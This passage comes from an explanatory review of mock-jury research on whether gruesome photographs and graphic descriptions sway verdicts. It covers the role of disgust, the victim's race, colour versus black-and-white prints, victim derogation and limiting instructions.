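With only 34 students in each group, however, a one-vote difference is weak evidence that gore has no effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of gruesome photographs, compared with neutral ones, runs from a conviction rate 20 percentage points lower to one 26 points higher. For neutral photographs compared with none, the interval runs from 10 to 48 points higher. The experiment is therefore good evidence that photographs increased convictions, but it doesn't show how much, if anything, the gore added.

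This is a problem for the claim that emotion causes the extra convictions. If jurors convict because gore disgusts them, neutral photographs should have left the conviction rate near 9%. In *Gore, gut feelings, and guilt*, a review of nine experiments, Van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden (2025) report that the gruesome photographs in this experiment raised disgust above the level in both other groups, so disgust at gore can't account for the ten extra guilty votes among students who saw neutral photographs.

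An emotional explanation is still possible, because any picture of a murder scene may be upsetting, even without a wound in it. According to the news release, the two kinds of photograph had similar effects on the students' overall emotional responses, which gives this explanation some support. If it is right, courts have been worrying about the wrong feature of the photographs, because a tamer picture would prejudice jurors about as much. A less emotional explanation is that photographs make the prosecution's story concrete and so make it seem better supported, which is close to Justice Souter's point in *Old Chief* about concrete evidence.

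### Graphic words

Bright and Goodman-Delahunty had earlier found an apparently strong effect of words alone. In a 2004 experiment, 68 students read about a man charged with murdering his estranged wife. In one version, the killer stabbed her in the chest. In the other, he tortured her for more than half an hour, cut her face beyond recognition and tried to behead her body. Of the students who read the milder version, 13.9% convicted, compared with 34.4% of those who read the torture version. Those percentages fit 5 of 36 students and 11 of 32.

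In *The grim power of grim evidence*, the legal blogger Anne Reed explains that this comparison is flawed because the researchers changed the crime as well as the language. A stranger might stab somebody once, but prolonged torture may point towards an enraged husband. In Lempert's terms, the torture could have a likelihood ratio above 1 for the husband's guilt, in which case even a calm juror would be right to convict more readily. When the 2006 experiment kept the crime the same and varied only how fully the transcript described the wounds, the effect of words disappeared.

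A newer experiment had a similar result for words. For the master's thesis *Gruesome evidence*, Ballew (2025) separately varied how gruesome the photographs and written descriptions were in a murder trial summary. Participants noticed that the graphic descriptions were more gruesome, but these descriptions did not increase their negative emotions or their ratings of the defendant's guilt. The gruesome photographs increased both, regardless of the description.

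Ballew's result for photographs fits less well with the theory that any picture can sway jurors, because the gruesome content made the difference. She measured guilt with ratings, which can pick up a shift in opinion too small to change a verdict from "not guilty" to "guilty". This may partly explain why gore made a difference in her experiment and almost none in the 2006 experiment.

Both experiments used written descriptions. Ballew suggests testing spoken ones, which would be closer to a trial, where jurors listen to a pathologist and see the victim's family listening.

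### Colour against black and white

*Seeing red* (Salerno, 2017) used larger samples and a stricter comparison. All participants received descriptions of the victim's injuries and saw neutral photographs. Some also saw gruesome photographs of the victim, in colour or in black and white. Any difference between the groups would therefore come from the gruesome photographs, not from having pictures at all.

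The evidence, which took about 20 minutes to go through, came from a real Australian case in which somebody had cut a woman's throat. In the first experiment, with 193 adults recruited online, colour photographs increased convictions by causing disgust, but black-and-white versions showing the same wounds did not. According to ASU News' *ASU professor looks at impact of color photos in court trials*, people who saw the colour photographs were 2.5 times as likely to convict as those who saw no gruesome photographs, and 1.5 times as likely as those who saw the black-and-white ones.

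ASU News also reports that black-and-white photographs made no difference compared with words. But if both ratios describe the same experiment, they imply that the black-and-white group was about 1.7 times as likely to convict as the group without gruesome photographs. "No difference" would then mean that the gap was too small to rule out chance in a sample of this size, which doesn't show that black-and-white photographs are harmless.

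The second experiment, with 354 adults, repeated the comparison and also varied the strength of the defence's case. Colour photographs again raised convictions through disgust, while black-and-white ones did not. But the direct comparison between colour and black and white was only marginally significant this time, according to the extracts from the paper in CONCEPT Professional Training's *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone*. The advantage of black and white was therefore less certain than after the first, smaller experiment.

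By varying the strength of the defence's case, Salerno could test whether gruesome photographs made people less responsive to it, which would be more worrying than a general readiness to convict. People who saw no gruesome photographs responded to a strong defence as they should, rating its evidence as stronger and being less likely to vote guilty. The strength of the defence made significantly less difference to people who saw the colour photographs. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a loss of discriminability.

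The loss was concentrated in jurors who were relatively aware of their own bodily sensations. Those with less bodily awareness responded to the strength of the defence whatever photographs they saw. Salerno had predicted that bodily awareness would matter, which makes the result more credible than a pattern found by searching through subgroups afterwards. But it rests on part of a sample already divided into six groups of about 59 people. In the more bodily aware jurors, black-and-white photographs also dulled the response to a strong defence, an effect that conviction rates alone would not show.

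Douglas and colleagues had found that black-and-white photographs raised convictions about as much as colour ones. Their control group may explain the conflict with Salerno's result. If the control students saw no photographs, then both photograph groups differed from them in seeing pictures as well as in seeing gore. The pictures alone may have doubled the convictions, as the neutral photographs did in 2006. Salerno's control group also saw pictures, so her black-and-white photographs could add only gore.

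This attractive explanation depends on what the control students saw in 1997. Douglas and colleagues write in their abstract that these students had no photographs of the victim, but van Doorn and colleagues list the control condition as non-gruesome photographs. If the control students did see other photographs, the results of the two experiments contradict each other.

In that case, Salerno's experiments deserve more weight. In their review, Van Doorn and colleagues rated each of hers four out of five for quality and the 1997 experiment one. Hers were also the only experiments in the review with at least 50 people in every group. But other researchers have not found a consistent advantage for black and white. Blokker (2015), in *Disgusted by Gruesome Evidence*, showed crime photographs to 141 young Dutch adults and found that the black-and-white versions caused more disgust than the colour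 ones, the opposite of what she had predicted. Her participants judged the crimes but did not decide whether a defendant was guilty, so her result is better evidence about emotion than about verdicts.

### Pictures that could not inform the decision

An increase in convictions is ambiguous when the photograph might have given jurors useful information. Salerno and Phalen (2020), in *The Impact of Gruesome Photographs on Mock Jurors' Emotional Responses*, avoided this ambiguity by choosing a case in which the photograph was almost irrelevant to the disputed question.

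The experiment used a case adapted from a real lawsuit. A man's car left the road and hit a guardrail, which pierced the car and severed his leg. He sued the manufacturer. Both sides agreed on how he lost the leg, and every participant read a medical expert's account of the injury. The dispute was about whether the company had knowingly cut corners by making a component smaller, which a photograph of the leg on a table could not help anyone decide.

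The researchers analysed responses from 211 adults, after removing 12 who could not correctly report which photographs they had seen. Everyone saw neutral pictures of the car and the guardrail. Some also saw the photograph of the leg three times: during the victim's testimony, the medical expert's testimony, and the closing statement by the victim's lawyer. Participants then rated their agreement with five conclusions drawn from the victim's evidence and five drawn from the company's. None of the ten concerned the injury; one was that the company knew the component was unsafe.

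People who saw the leg reported more disgust. The more disgust people reported, the more they agreed with the victim's unrelated arguments and the less they agreed with the company's. Both tendencies were associated with finding the company liable. Colour made no significant difference to emotions or verdicts, so the researchers combined the colour and black-and-white groups.

The shifts in the ratings were small. Seeing the photograph raised disgust by about half a point on a five-point scale. Each extra point of disgust went with about a third of a point more agreement with the victim's unrelated arguments and about a fifth of a point less agreement with the company's, on seven-point scales. Multiplying these figures gives a shift of about 0.17 points towards the victim's arguments and 0.09 points away from the company's. Shifts of that size would matter only for jurors who were nearly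 undecided, though a disputed lawsuit may have several.

Oddly, the photograph had no effect on damages, even though the severity of the injury is much more relevant to how much the victim should receive than to whether the company was at fault. Earlier civil experiments, which Salerno and Phalen review, don't form a consistent pattern either. In a 1982 experiment, people awarded higher damages after seeing photographs of an injured child. In a 1976 experiment, photographs of an injured hand didn't change ratings of negligence but made more people willing to award something. In a 2011 experiment by Bright and Goodman-Delahunty, people who saw photographs of a girl with a bleeding head wound returned more verdicts against the defendant. All three experiments used students, and the two older ones had small samples.

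The same review describes a 1991 experiment by Kassin and Garfield in which people who saw a visual depiction of a crime scene became more emotional than people who did not see it. They also set a lower standard of proof, which is the kind of criterion shift Lempert described.

### The victim's race

*White Mock Jurors' Moral Emotional Responses to Viewing Female Victim Photographs* (Phalen, Salerno and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the effect of a photograph depends on who is in it. The researchers showed 1,261 White participants a video of a murder trial in which the female victim was White, Black or Latina. Participants saw photographs of her alive, photographs of her body, both or neither. The researchers photographed volunteers, which gave them more control over the images than using photographs from a real case would have.

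When the victim was White or Latina, but not when she was Black, photographs of her body increased guilty verdicts by evoking emotions such as anger and disgust. The researchers had expected this effect only for White victims. Adding photographs of the victim alive increased convictions further by evoking sympathy and empathy, but only when she was White.

The victim's race does not change what a wound proves about the defendant, so any information jurors get from photographs of the body should be about the same in each version of the trial. The uneven result suggests that at least some of the effect came from how much the participants cared about the victim. A judge deciding whether to admit a photograph may therefore miss a large part of what makes it prejudicial by considering only colour, enlargement and the amount of blood. Since all the participants were White, the experiment can't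 show whether other jurors would respond in the same way to victims of their own race.

Several US states, including Oklahoma, Oregon, Tennessee and Utah, require judges to let prosecutors show photographs of the living victim in murder trials, even though these seldom prove anything about the crime. Supporters hope that the pictures will humanise victims, but in this experiment they increased convictions only when the victim was White. An earlier experiment, which Phalen and colleagues cite, found no significant effect when jurors saw photographs of the living victim but not of the body, so the contrast between the two may be important.

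### Experiments that found little or no effect

In *The impact of gruesome evidence on mock juror decision making*, Nemeth (2002) tried to reproduce and extend the 1997 experiment with a simulated capital trial. He varied the photographs and the testimony separately, but neither affected verdicts or sentences. As a manipulation check, he also asked participants how gruesome the evidence was, and their answers did not differ as they should have. If participants did not find the gruesome version more gruesome, we can't learn much from the experiment about how gore affects jurors.

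In another experiment, Nemeth put participants into an angry, sad or neutral mood and then showed them mildly or highly gruesome photographs. Neither their mood nor how gruesome the photographs were changed their verdicts, but the highly gruesome photographs made them more likely to choose a death sentence. This is consistent with gore affecting how harshly people want to punish a crime more than who they believe committed it.

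A larger experiment by Edwards and Mottarella in 2014 had the same problem with its manipulation check. As van Doorn and colleagues describe it, 532 American students judged a murder case with graphic images, neutral images or none, and some also heard an audio recording. The graphic evidence had no significant effect on any of the nine emotional states measured, and the students did not find it particularly gruesome. Van Doorn and colleagues treat this as a limit on the experiment's validity.

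That may well be true, but a muted reaction from students to graphic pictures from a murder case is also roughly what Justice Dunford expected of jurors. The experiment is better evidence about emotion than about verdicts, since Salerno and Phalen cite it among those in which gruesome images made people more willing to convict or punish. *Preserving the right to a fair trial* (Edwards, 2012), a thesis with 300 participants and a similar design, did find that graphic photographs increased sadness and surprise more than neutral photographs or none. People who heard the audio recording also said they were less able to decide fairly, so jurors do sometimes notice that evidence is affecting them.

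In the first experiment in Bean's *The Effects of Differential Exposure to Gruesome Photographs on Mock Jurors' Emotions* (2020), participants saw a single gruesome photograph briefly near the start of the trial, briefly near the end, for a prolonged period, or not at all. Verdicts did not differ between the groups, but prolonged exposure raised disgust, which was associated with harsher punishment. In the second experiment, participants who saw gruesome photographs felt more disgust, which made them more likely to convict, but the photographs did not lead to harsher punishment.

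Two of her comparisons relate to concerns that appeal judges have raised. Her comparison of early and late viewing was inconclusive, so it does not settle the concern in *Loughry* about the timing of the worst videos. She also compared one photograph, shown repeatedly, with four similar ones shown for the same total time, and found no significant difference in disgust, verdicts or punishment. This suggests that time spent looking may matter more than the number of pictures, but four photographs are far fewer than the 35 in the North Carolina case.

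### The size of the effect

A meta-analysis can average the results of experiments that disagree this much. *Impact of Gruesome Photographic Evidence on Legal Decisions* (Grady, Reiser, Garcia and colleagues, 2018) combined 23 studies with 4,868 participants in total. It measured the effect with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of responses within a group, corrected for small samples. A g of 0 means no difference, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

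Across all the studies, gruesome photographs increased guilty verdicts, findings of liability or punishments by 0.143, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.055 to 0.232. But the average conceals a big difference between two kinds of study. A standard conversion from g to odds shows what the figures would mean for a trial in which 40% of jurors convict without gruesome photographs:

| What the comparison group saw | Hedges' g | Convictions with gruesome photographs, if 40% without |
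|---|---|---|
| No photographs | 0.450 | About 60% |
| Neutral photographs | 0.077 | About 43% |
| All studies combined | 0.143 | About 46% |

Many studies therefore support the 2006 experiment's result. Most of the rise comes with having pictures, and the gore adds a little more. Grady and colleagues found that the difference between the two kinds of study was larger than chance would easily explain (p = .004). But their estimates come from different studies with different trials, so the exact share due to gore is uncertain.

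The figures also help explain why the individual experiments conflict. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 43%, a researcher would need more than 3,000 volunteers in each of two groups, a larger total than in Grady and colleagues' whole meta-analysis. Even a rise to 60% would take about 95 per group. Douglas and colleagues had about 40, and Bright and Goodman-Delahunty had 34. With samples this small, some experiments will miss a real effect, and those that detect it will tend to exaggerate it.

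The 0.077 estimate is relevant when a judge is choosing between a gruesome photograph and a milder one. The 0.450 estimate is relevant when the choice is between a photograph and a pathologist's testimony alone, because excluding the photograph removes the effect of the picture as well as the effect of the gore. But the 0.450 may include some legitimate persuasion, since a photograph can make testimony easier to follow or settle a doubt about how bad a wound was. The meta-analysis cannot separate that from prejudice.

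Grady and colleagues thought psychologists had perhaps made recommendations to courts too soon. Later reviewers have been more confident. True (2026), in *How a Classic Psychological Study Contributed to the Understanding of Graphic Evidence*, finds strong evidence that graphic evidence can be prejudicial. There is good evidence that some gruesome photographs sway some jurors for bad reasons, and the best of it comes from the experiments with the severed leg and the victim's race. But the evidence that gore usually has a large effect on verdicts is poor.

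A small average effect could still hide large effects in particular trials. The photographs in Salerno's experiment affected some jurors much more than others, and the photographs in the experiment on race affected verdicts for some victims but not others. Van Doorn and colleagues also cite a theory of blame that says emotion has more influence when the evidence is ambiguous. If the theory is right, photographs would do the most harm in close cases, where a small shift matters most.

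Some of the psychologists also misstate the law, which makes their results seem more decisive for courts than they are. Grady and colleagues say in their abstract that the federal rules admit photographs if their value substantially outweighs their prejudicial impact, and Edwards makes the same mistake. This standard is close to Utah's abandoned test for gruesome photographs. Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude a photograph as prejudicial only if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. A judge who expected a shift of about three points would therefore probably admit any photograph that helped to settle a real dispute.

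### From volunteers to real juries

The participants in these experiments were mostly students or members of online panels, and they knew their answers would not send anyone to prison. Van Doorn and colleagues think the research therefore probably underestimates the influence of emotion, since gruesome evidence may have a stronger impact in a real trial. Reed mentions an Australian juror who vomited after hours of medical evidence that included photographs of a little girl's injuries. Volunteers can also opt out. Blokker's consent form warned people that they might find the photographs shocking, and those who would have reacted most strongly may have declined to take part.

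On the other hand, the experiments may overstate the effect of photographs. When a mock trial takes 20 minutes, a few photographs make up a large part of it. In a real trial lasting several weeks, jurors might see the same photographs for a few minutes and hear dozens of witnesses before they vote. By then, the shock may have worn off, or they may have found better reasons to convict or acquit.

Most research on gruesome photographs has had volunteers read trial summaries or transcripts, although Phalen and colleagues used a video. The format can itself affect judgments. According to *Intimate partner rape* (2026), some researchers have found that people blame the victim less when they watch a trial on video than when they read about it. A written summary may also exaggerate the effect of adding any picture, because readers have no faces, voices or courtroom to attend to. *The effect of verdict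 system on juror decisions* (2024), a meta-analysis on a different question about juries, describes better simulations. They used trial videos of about an hour, made with help from legal professionals and filmed in real courtrooms.

Real jurors also have to discuss the case and agree on a verdict, whereas nearly all the volunteers decided alone. Deliberation might weaken the photographs' effect if a calmer juror reminds the others about the alibi, or strengthen it if several angry jurors encourage each other. Van Doorn and colleagues consider both possibilities plausible and call for experiments that include deliberation. The American Bar Foundation project on gruesome photographs lists group discussion among the safeguards it is testing.

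These experiments have no known right verdict, and using real jurors, a full trial and a week of deliberation would not change that. In the 2006 experiment, 3 students convicted without seeing photographs and 14 convicted after seeing them. The photographs may have led 11 more students to convict an innocent man. But if the defendant was guilty, 31 of the 34 students who saw no photographs reached the wrong verdict, and the students who saw them were more accurate. Salerno's second experiment partly avoids this problem, because jurors should convict less often when the defence is strong, whether or not the defendant committed the murder.

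## Studies of whether emotion explains the effect

A gruesome photograph might raise convictions by showing jurors something the testimony left out, which gives a court little reason to object, or by disgusting them, which is much closer to what the drafters of Rule 403 meant by unfair prejudice. Both could produce the same number of guilty votes, so psychologists also ask jurors what they feel and test whether those feelings explain the photograph's effect on the verdict.

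### From photograph to disgust to verdict

Mediation is a statistical pattern in which a cause appears to affect an outcome through an intermediate step. Here, the photograph would affect the verdict by causing disgust. A researcher has to find that people who see the photograph feel more disgust than people who don't, and that among people who see the same pictures, those who feel more disgust convict more often. Multiplying these two effects gives the indirect effect, the part of the change in verdicts that the analysis attributes to disgust. The rest is the direct effect.

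An emotion can explain the photographs' effect on verdicts only if the photographs raise that emotion and the emotion affects verdicts. In the first experiment in *Seeing red*, Salerno's paper on colour photographs, both angry jurors and disgusted jurors were more likely to convict. But the photographs raised only disgust, according to the extracts published by CONCEPT Professional Training, so anger could not explain their effect.

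Researchers have to check that participants found the gruesome photographs more gruesome than the alternative. They should ask about each emotion and its target separately, since anger at a defendant is different from anger at what happened. Ideally they ask before the verdict, because someone who has just convicted a man of murder may report more anger at him to be consistent with the verdict. But asking early may make jurors think about their feelings when they vote.

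Even with perfect measurements, random assignment establishes only the causal link from photograph to disgust. The researcher decides at random who sees the photograph, so any difference in disgust between the groups is, apart from chance, an effect of the photograph. But the researcher doesn't assign how disgusted each juror feels, so the more disgusted jurors may differ in other ways, such as being sterner about crime in general.

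An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose a photograph raises every juror's disgust by one point. It also raises the conviction rate by ten percentage points, but only because it clarifies how the victim died. Disgust changes nobody's vote. Stern jurors, however, are both easily disgusted and quick to convict, so the conviction rate is ten percentage points higher for each extra point of disgust. The indirect effect is then 1 × 10 = 10 percentage points and the direct effect is zero, so the analysis would wrongly attribute the whole increase to disgust.

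Researchers can avoid the problem by changing disgust without changing the evidence. An article in The Jury Expert, which Salerno co-wrote, describes an experiment in which people judged a wrongdoer more harshly after smelling something disgusting that had nothing to do with the case. This is better evidence that disgust causes harsh judgments, but the effect seems weak at best. A 2015 meta-analysis by Landy and Goodwin, which van Doorn and colleagues cite, found a small average effect that disappeared after a correction for publication bias.

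### Nine experiments, emotion by emotion

For their review, van Doorn and colleagues searched for experiments that examined emotion as the link between gruesome evidence and decisions about guilt. They found 290 publications after removing duplicates. Eight qualified, and these contained nine experiments.

They scored each experiment out of five, with one point each for having a representative sample, having at least 50 people per condition, checking that the gruesome evidence seemed gruesome, using more than one form of evidence (such as photographs and text), and measuring more than one type of emotion. Salerno's two experiments scored highest and the one by Douglas and colleagues scored lowest. Bright and Goodman-Delahunty's experiment, Edwards and Mottarella's, and one from Perez's 2016 doctoral dissertation each scored three. The other three scored two.

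| Emotion | Experiments that tested it | Experiments that found mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 6 | 3 (Salerno's two, Perez) |
| Anger, outrage or hostility | 8 | 2 (Douglas and colleagues; Bright and Goodman-Delahunty, for anger at the defendant only) |
| Sadness | 6 | 2 (Douglas and colleagues, Perez) |
| Fear or anxiety | 6 | 1 (Douglas and colleagues, for anxiety but not anguish) |
| General negative mood | 2 | 0 |

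Van Doorn and colleagues conclude that the effect on guilt decisions comes mainly from disgust, and less from fear, sadness and anger.

Three of the six experiments found that disgust mediated the effect, and their results are stronger evidence than those of the three that did not. They had 954 participants in total, compared with 322 in the others. In Matsuo and Itoh's experiment, the photographs did not significantly raise disgust, so it could not show how disgust affects verdicts. Cush and Goodman-Delahunty combined disgust with anger and contempt in a single measure and reported no mediation analysis. They did report that 86% of participants denied relying on emotion, but Douglas and colleagues found that jurors are poor judges of this. Only Bright and Goodman-Delahunty's small experiment found that gruesome photographs raised disgust but that disgust did not explain the verdicts.

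The positive results also rest on limited evidence. Two of the three come from a single paper, and the second of those experiments largely repeated the first. If something about Salerno's photographs made disgust unusually important, both results would share the flaw. Counting papers instead of experiments, two support disgust as the explanation and three do not. The remaining positive result is from Perez's dissertation, where sadness and contempt also mediated the effect. Unpleasant feelings tend to rise together, so it is hard to tell which of the three explains the effect, if any does. The experiments on the severed leg and on the victim's race also point towards disgust, but Salerno co-wrote both. A positive result from an unconnected laboratory, using a different case, would add more than another experiment by Salerno.

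The quality scores don't settle whether emotion explains the effect, because none of the five points depends on whether the researchers measured emotion before the verdict, or on anything else about the link from emotion to verdict. The point for a representative sample went to Salerno's experiments and Perez's, all of which recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people sign up for small paid tasks. Its users are more varied than a class of psychology students, but they are not a random sample of jurors. Perez lost the point for sample size because the 407 participants were spread over twelve versions of the trial, even though about 200 of them saw each kind of photograph.

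The target of anger seems to matter. Bright and Goodman-Delahunty found that anger at the defendant mediated the effect of the photographs, while anger at the event did not. This makes sense, because a guilty verdict is a way of acting on anger at the defendant. The other positive result for anger is doubtful. Van Doorn and colleagues write that the photographs in Douglas and colleagues' experiment triggered outrage and vengefulness, but their own table of results lists no significant effect of the photographs on either. Outraged students convicted more often, but the photographs may not have caused their outrage. The experiment's result for sadness has the same problem.

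Testing emotions one at a time could also miss effects that depend on a combination of them. The Jury Expert article describes a mock murder trial in which angrier people felt more moral outrage at the defendant, and outraged people were more confident that he was guilty. But anger was linked to outrage only in people who also felt at least moderate disgust, whereas disgust was linked to outrage even in people who felt no anger. Everyone in the study saw the same gruesome photographs, so these links are correlational, but they suggest why anger alone so often fails to explain verdicts.

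Only one of the nine experiments relied on written descriptions alone, and it did not measure disgust. The review therefore doesn't show whether a graphic description could disgust jurors into convicting, or whether only a picture could.

### Three theories of how feelings become blame

In the psychologist Joseph Forgas's affect infusion model, feelings influence judgments most when people work out an answer in an open-ended way, and least when they know exactly what information they need. A juror might mistake the bad feeling from a photograph for a sense that the defendant is guilty, or pay more attention to evidence that matches the feeling. If the model is right, any strong negative emotion can increase convictions.

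According to Mark Alicke's culpable control model, people who react badly to a harmful event want to blame somebody, so they look for evidence that justifies blaming the suspect. The model predicts that upset jurors will discount a good defence, and that emotion will matter most when the evidence is ambiguous.

Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner's appraisal tendency framework treats each emotion separately. Anger and disgust come with a feeling of certainty, while fear and sadness come with uncertainty, which makes people think more carefully. The framework predicts that anger and disgust will increase convictions and that fear and sadness mostly will not.

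Van Doorn and colleagues think their results fit the appraisal tendency framework and count against the two more general theories. The results for disgust and fear do fit the framework, but six of the eight experiments on anger, its clearest case, found no mediation. The evidence against the general theories is also weak. Only two experiments tested general negative mood, and the photographs did not significantly raise it in either, so a change in mood could not have affected the verdicts.

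Salerno's second experiment supports both general theories. She based her prediction that bodily awareness would matter on the affect infusion model, and the culpable control model predicts the weaker response to a strong defence. All three theories could be partly right, since one is mainly about which emotions matter and the other two are about how emotions change a judgment.

For a court, how emotion changes a judgment matters more than which emotion it is. Jurors who mistake their disgust for a sense that the defendant is guilty would need less evidence to convict (a criterion shift), while jurors who read the evidence in a biased way would be worse at telling guilty defendants from innocent ones (lower discriminability).

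In *Jurymen Seldom Rule Against a Person That They Like*, Phalen, Bettis and colleagues (2025) looked for biased reading in civil trials. Their 2,041 online participants each read about one of three lawsuits, against a doctor who missed a torn aorta, an insurer accused of handling a claim in bad faith, or a genetic testing company accused of failing to detect a risk of cystic fibrosis. Participants gave a verdict and then rated their resentment, outrage and disgust towards the defendant. They also rated their agreement with statements from each side that the researchers considered unrelated to the defendant's behaviour.

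The odds of a verdict against the defendant were about 3.5 times as high for each extra point of negative emotion on a five-point scale. Among participants who found the defendant liable, damages were also about 14% higher for each point. Participants with stronger negative feelings agreed more with the plaintiff's unrelated evidence and less with the defendant's. This held even in the case against the doctor, where participants found the defence evidence more persuasive overall.

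The associations are strong and the sample is large, but they are poor evidence that emotion came first. The researchers did not vary anyone's emotions, and measured those emotions after the verdict. They acknowledge that agreeing with the plaintiff might have caused the anger, or that each might have strengthened the other. Some of the "unrelated" evidence also gives people a good reason to feel differently about the defendant. One statement was that doctors would have found the torn aorta if the patient had not refused X-rays and other tests. A juror who believes this should be less angry with the doctor. The experiment with the severed leg is better evidence of biased reading because its researchers at least chose at random who saw the photograph.

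### Emotions that inform

Even a flawless experiment proving that disgust causes the extra convictions would not prove that the photographs were unfairly prejudicial. Bandes and Salerno, in *Emotion, Proof and Prejudice* (2014), argue that courts are wrong to treat emotion as opposed to reason. Fear of a snake alerts a person to danger, and outrage at a crime can be a judgment about how bad the crime was. They cite the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's work with brain-damaged patients who had lost their emotions but kept their other mental faculties. These patients made decisions that harmed themselves or others, or could not decide at all.

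Bandes and Salerno also point out that judges often admit a photograph that repeats a pathologist's testimony because the photograph is more persuasive, as *Old Chief* allows, and that much of this persuasive power comes from emotion. A judge who treats vividness as part of a photograph's value and emotion as part of its danger may therefore be counting the same thing both for and against admitting it.

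They suggest that judges ask what the evidence is meant to convey, how emotion affects that, and whether the emotion helps or hinders the purpose of the proceeding. At a death penalty hearing, where jurors may have to decide whether a murder was especially cruel, horror at a photograph may help them appreciate how cruel it was. That horror doesn't help them decide whether the defendant was the killer.

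In Lempert's terms, the juror's horror has a likelihood ratio of 1 for guilt if the juror would be equally horrified whoever committed the murder. It can have a ratio above 1 for the cruelty of the killing, because a crueller killing would probably have horrified the juror more.

This is a convincing argument against inferring prejudice from a juror's tears. It is a weaker defence of showing gruesome photographs at the guilt stage, and Bandes and Salerno don't offer it as one. Damasio's patients may show that people decide badly without emotions, but that doesn't show that more disgust improves a verdict. The clearest examples of useful emotion also concern how much punishment a crime deserves, where the jury has to make a moral judgment.

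One of their cases is harder to classify. In *State v. Collins*, a Tennessee case from 1998, a 19-year-old student had given birth in her bathroom, and the prosecution accused her of knowingly killing the baby. The trial judge at first thought the jury had heard enough evidence about the baby, but after a recess he admitted photographs. He could not picture a baby of seven pounds and six ounces from the number alone, and he thought its size might show whether she had known what was happening. The appeals court held that he was wrong to admit them, because they added nothing to the medical testimony on any disputed point and colour pictures of a bruised and bloodied infant were obviously prejudicial. Bandes and Salerno agree with the trial judge that a photograph conveys something different from a description, and they fault the appeals court for not explaining what made these photographs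 so objectionable.

A mock jury study could test whether such photographs inform jurors or only upset them. Some participants would read about a full-term baby and others about a very premature one that a frightened student might not have recognised as a baby. Half of each group would also see a photograph of the baby, and the two photographs would be equally distressing. If the photographs inform jurors about what the student must have known, they should raise convictions in the full-term case and lower them in the premature one. If they only upset jurors, convictions should rise in both.

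A trial judge can't run this experiment, but can ask a similar question about a photograph: would it upset jurors just as much if the disputed fact were false? If so, their distress can't help them decide that fact, and the judge should look for the photograph's value as evidence in something else it shows, such as the size of the baby.

### Thinking worse of an innocent victim

Courts mostly worry that emotion will turn jurors against the accused, but it can also turn people against the victim. In a 1960s experiment, participants watched what they thought was live video of a woman receiving painful electric shocks. Those who believed the shocks would continue rated her as less likeable than did those who were told the shocks had ended. Psychologists call this victim derogation. The usual explanation is that people want to believe the world is just, and they find a victim's suffering easier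 to accept if they think the victim is not a very good person.

*Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* (Dawtry, Callan and colleagues, 2020) combined 55 experiments on victim derogation, with 5,947 participants in total. The average effect was small, at 0.15 standard deviations, and publication bias may have inflated it. The effect was larger in experiments with more emotional impact, such as those that used video instead of text. But the high-impact experiments were mostly the older ones, so changes in attitudes towards victims over time might explain the difference.

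To separate the two explanations, Dawtry and colleagues showed 561 people either real security camera footage of a robbery or assault, or a written description of the same events. The footage made no difference when participants rated the victim's character. But when they compared the victim with themselves, those who had watched the footage judged the victim more harshly, by about 0.6 points on an 11-point scale. The researchers suspect that a comparison makes it easier to express a negative view that would otherwise seem callous.

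In a further experiment with 801 people, Dawtry and colleagues told half the participants that the victim was a drug dealer whom a rival gang had attacked. Footage lowered ratings of the innocent victim by about 0.8 points but made no significant difference to ratings of the drug dealer. Dawtry and colleagues argue that if the footage lowered ratings just by showing more detail, it would have lowered them for both victims. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, because participants learned about the drug dealing after the footage or description, and that information may have outweighed anything they had noticed earlier.

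Participants in both experiments watched video of an attack instead of seeing photographs of its results, and they were not asked for a verdict. The photographs in the experiment on victims' race seem to have had the opposite effect for some victims, since pictures of a White victim alive increased convictions through sympathy. But Dawtry and colleagues also cite a mock jury study in which more severe harm to a victim aroused stronger emotions, which were associated with more blame for the victim.

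A slightly lower opinion of the victim may not matter in a murder trial where the victim's character is not in dispute, but it could matter a great deal in an assault trial where the defendant says the victim attacked first. Graphic footage of the injuries might then make jurors both angrier about the assault and more willing to believe that the victim started it.

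## Softened evidence in practice: instructions, black-and-white prints and illustrations

Besides simply admitting or excluding a troubling photograph, a judge can tell jurors how to use it, have it printed in black and white, or replace it with a drawing or a model. These compromises are meant to preserve what the photograph proves while reducing the shock. Whether they succeed depends on how jurors respond to the instruction, or on what the substitute leaves out.

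### Telling jurors how to use a photograph

The simplest compromise is a limiting instruction. American law presumes that jurors follow these instructions, as the Supreme Court repeated in *Samia v. United States*. Stetson University's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* (2025), an essay by a teacher of evidence law, calls the presumption "an article of faith in the law" and argues that it can justify admitting almost anything. More than three-quarters of the 138 practising attorneys McCowan surveyed had encountered prejudicial evidence in their own cases, and they worried that instructions did little to counter it. But lawyers don't see jurors deliberate, so their doubts are not much better evidence of whether instructions work than the courts' confidence is.

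*The Influence of Limiting Instructions on Processing and Judgments* (Cush and Goodman-Delahunty, 2006) tested whether the timing of a limiting instruction matters. Its 108 mock jurors saw either gruesome or neutral photographs. Some received a limiting instruction before the evidence, some afterwards, and some not at all. Those instructed beforehand read the evidence more favourably to the defendant and convicted significantly less often than either other group.

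The gruesome photographs increased compassion for the victim and negative feelings about the crime, but they didn't make people more likely to convict than the neutral photographs did. The early instruction therefore can't have lowered convictions by cancelling an effect of the gore. It may have countered the influence of photographs in general, since everyone saw some, or it may have caused a criterion shift, making jurors more reluctant to convict whatever the evidence.

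To separate these explanations, researchers have to vary the evidence and the instruction independently. *Graphic Evidence of Violence* (Thompson and Dennison, 2004) did so with 128 students, who read a murder trial summary with or without graphic evidence. Half received a standard instruction and half one written specifically for graphic evidence. The design is sound, but each of the four groups had only about 32 students. If graphic evidence raised convictions by 20 percentage points and the special instruction removed the whole increase, an experiment of this size would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting that.

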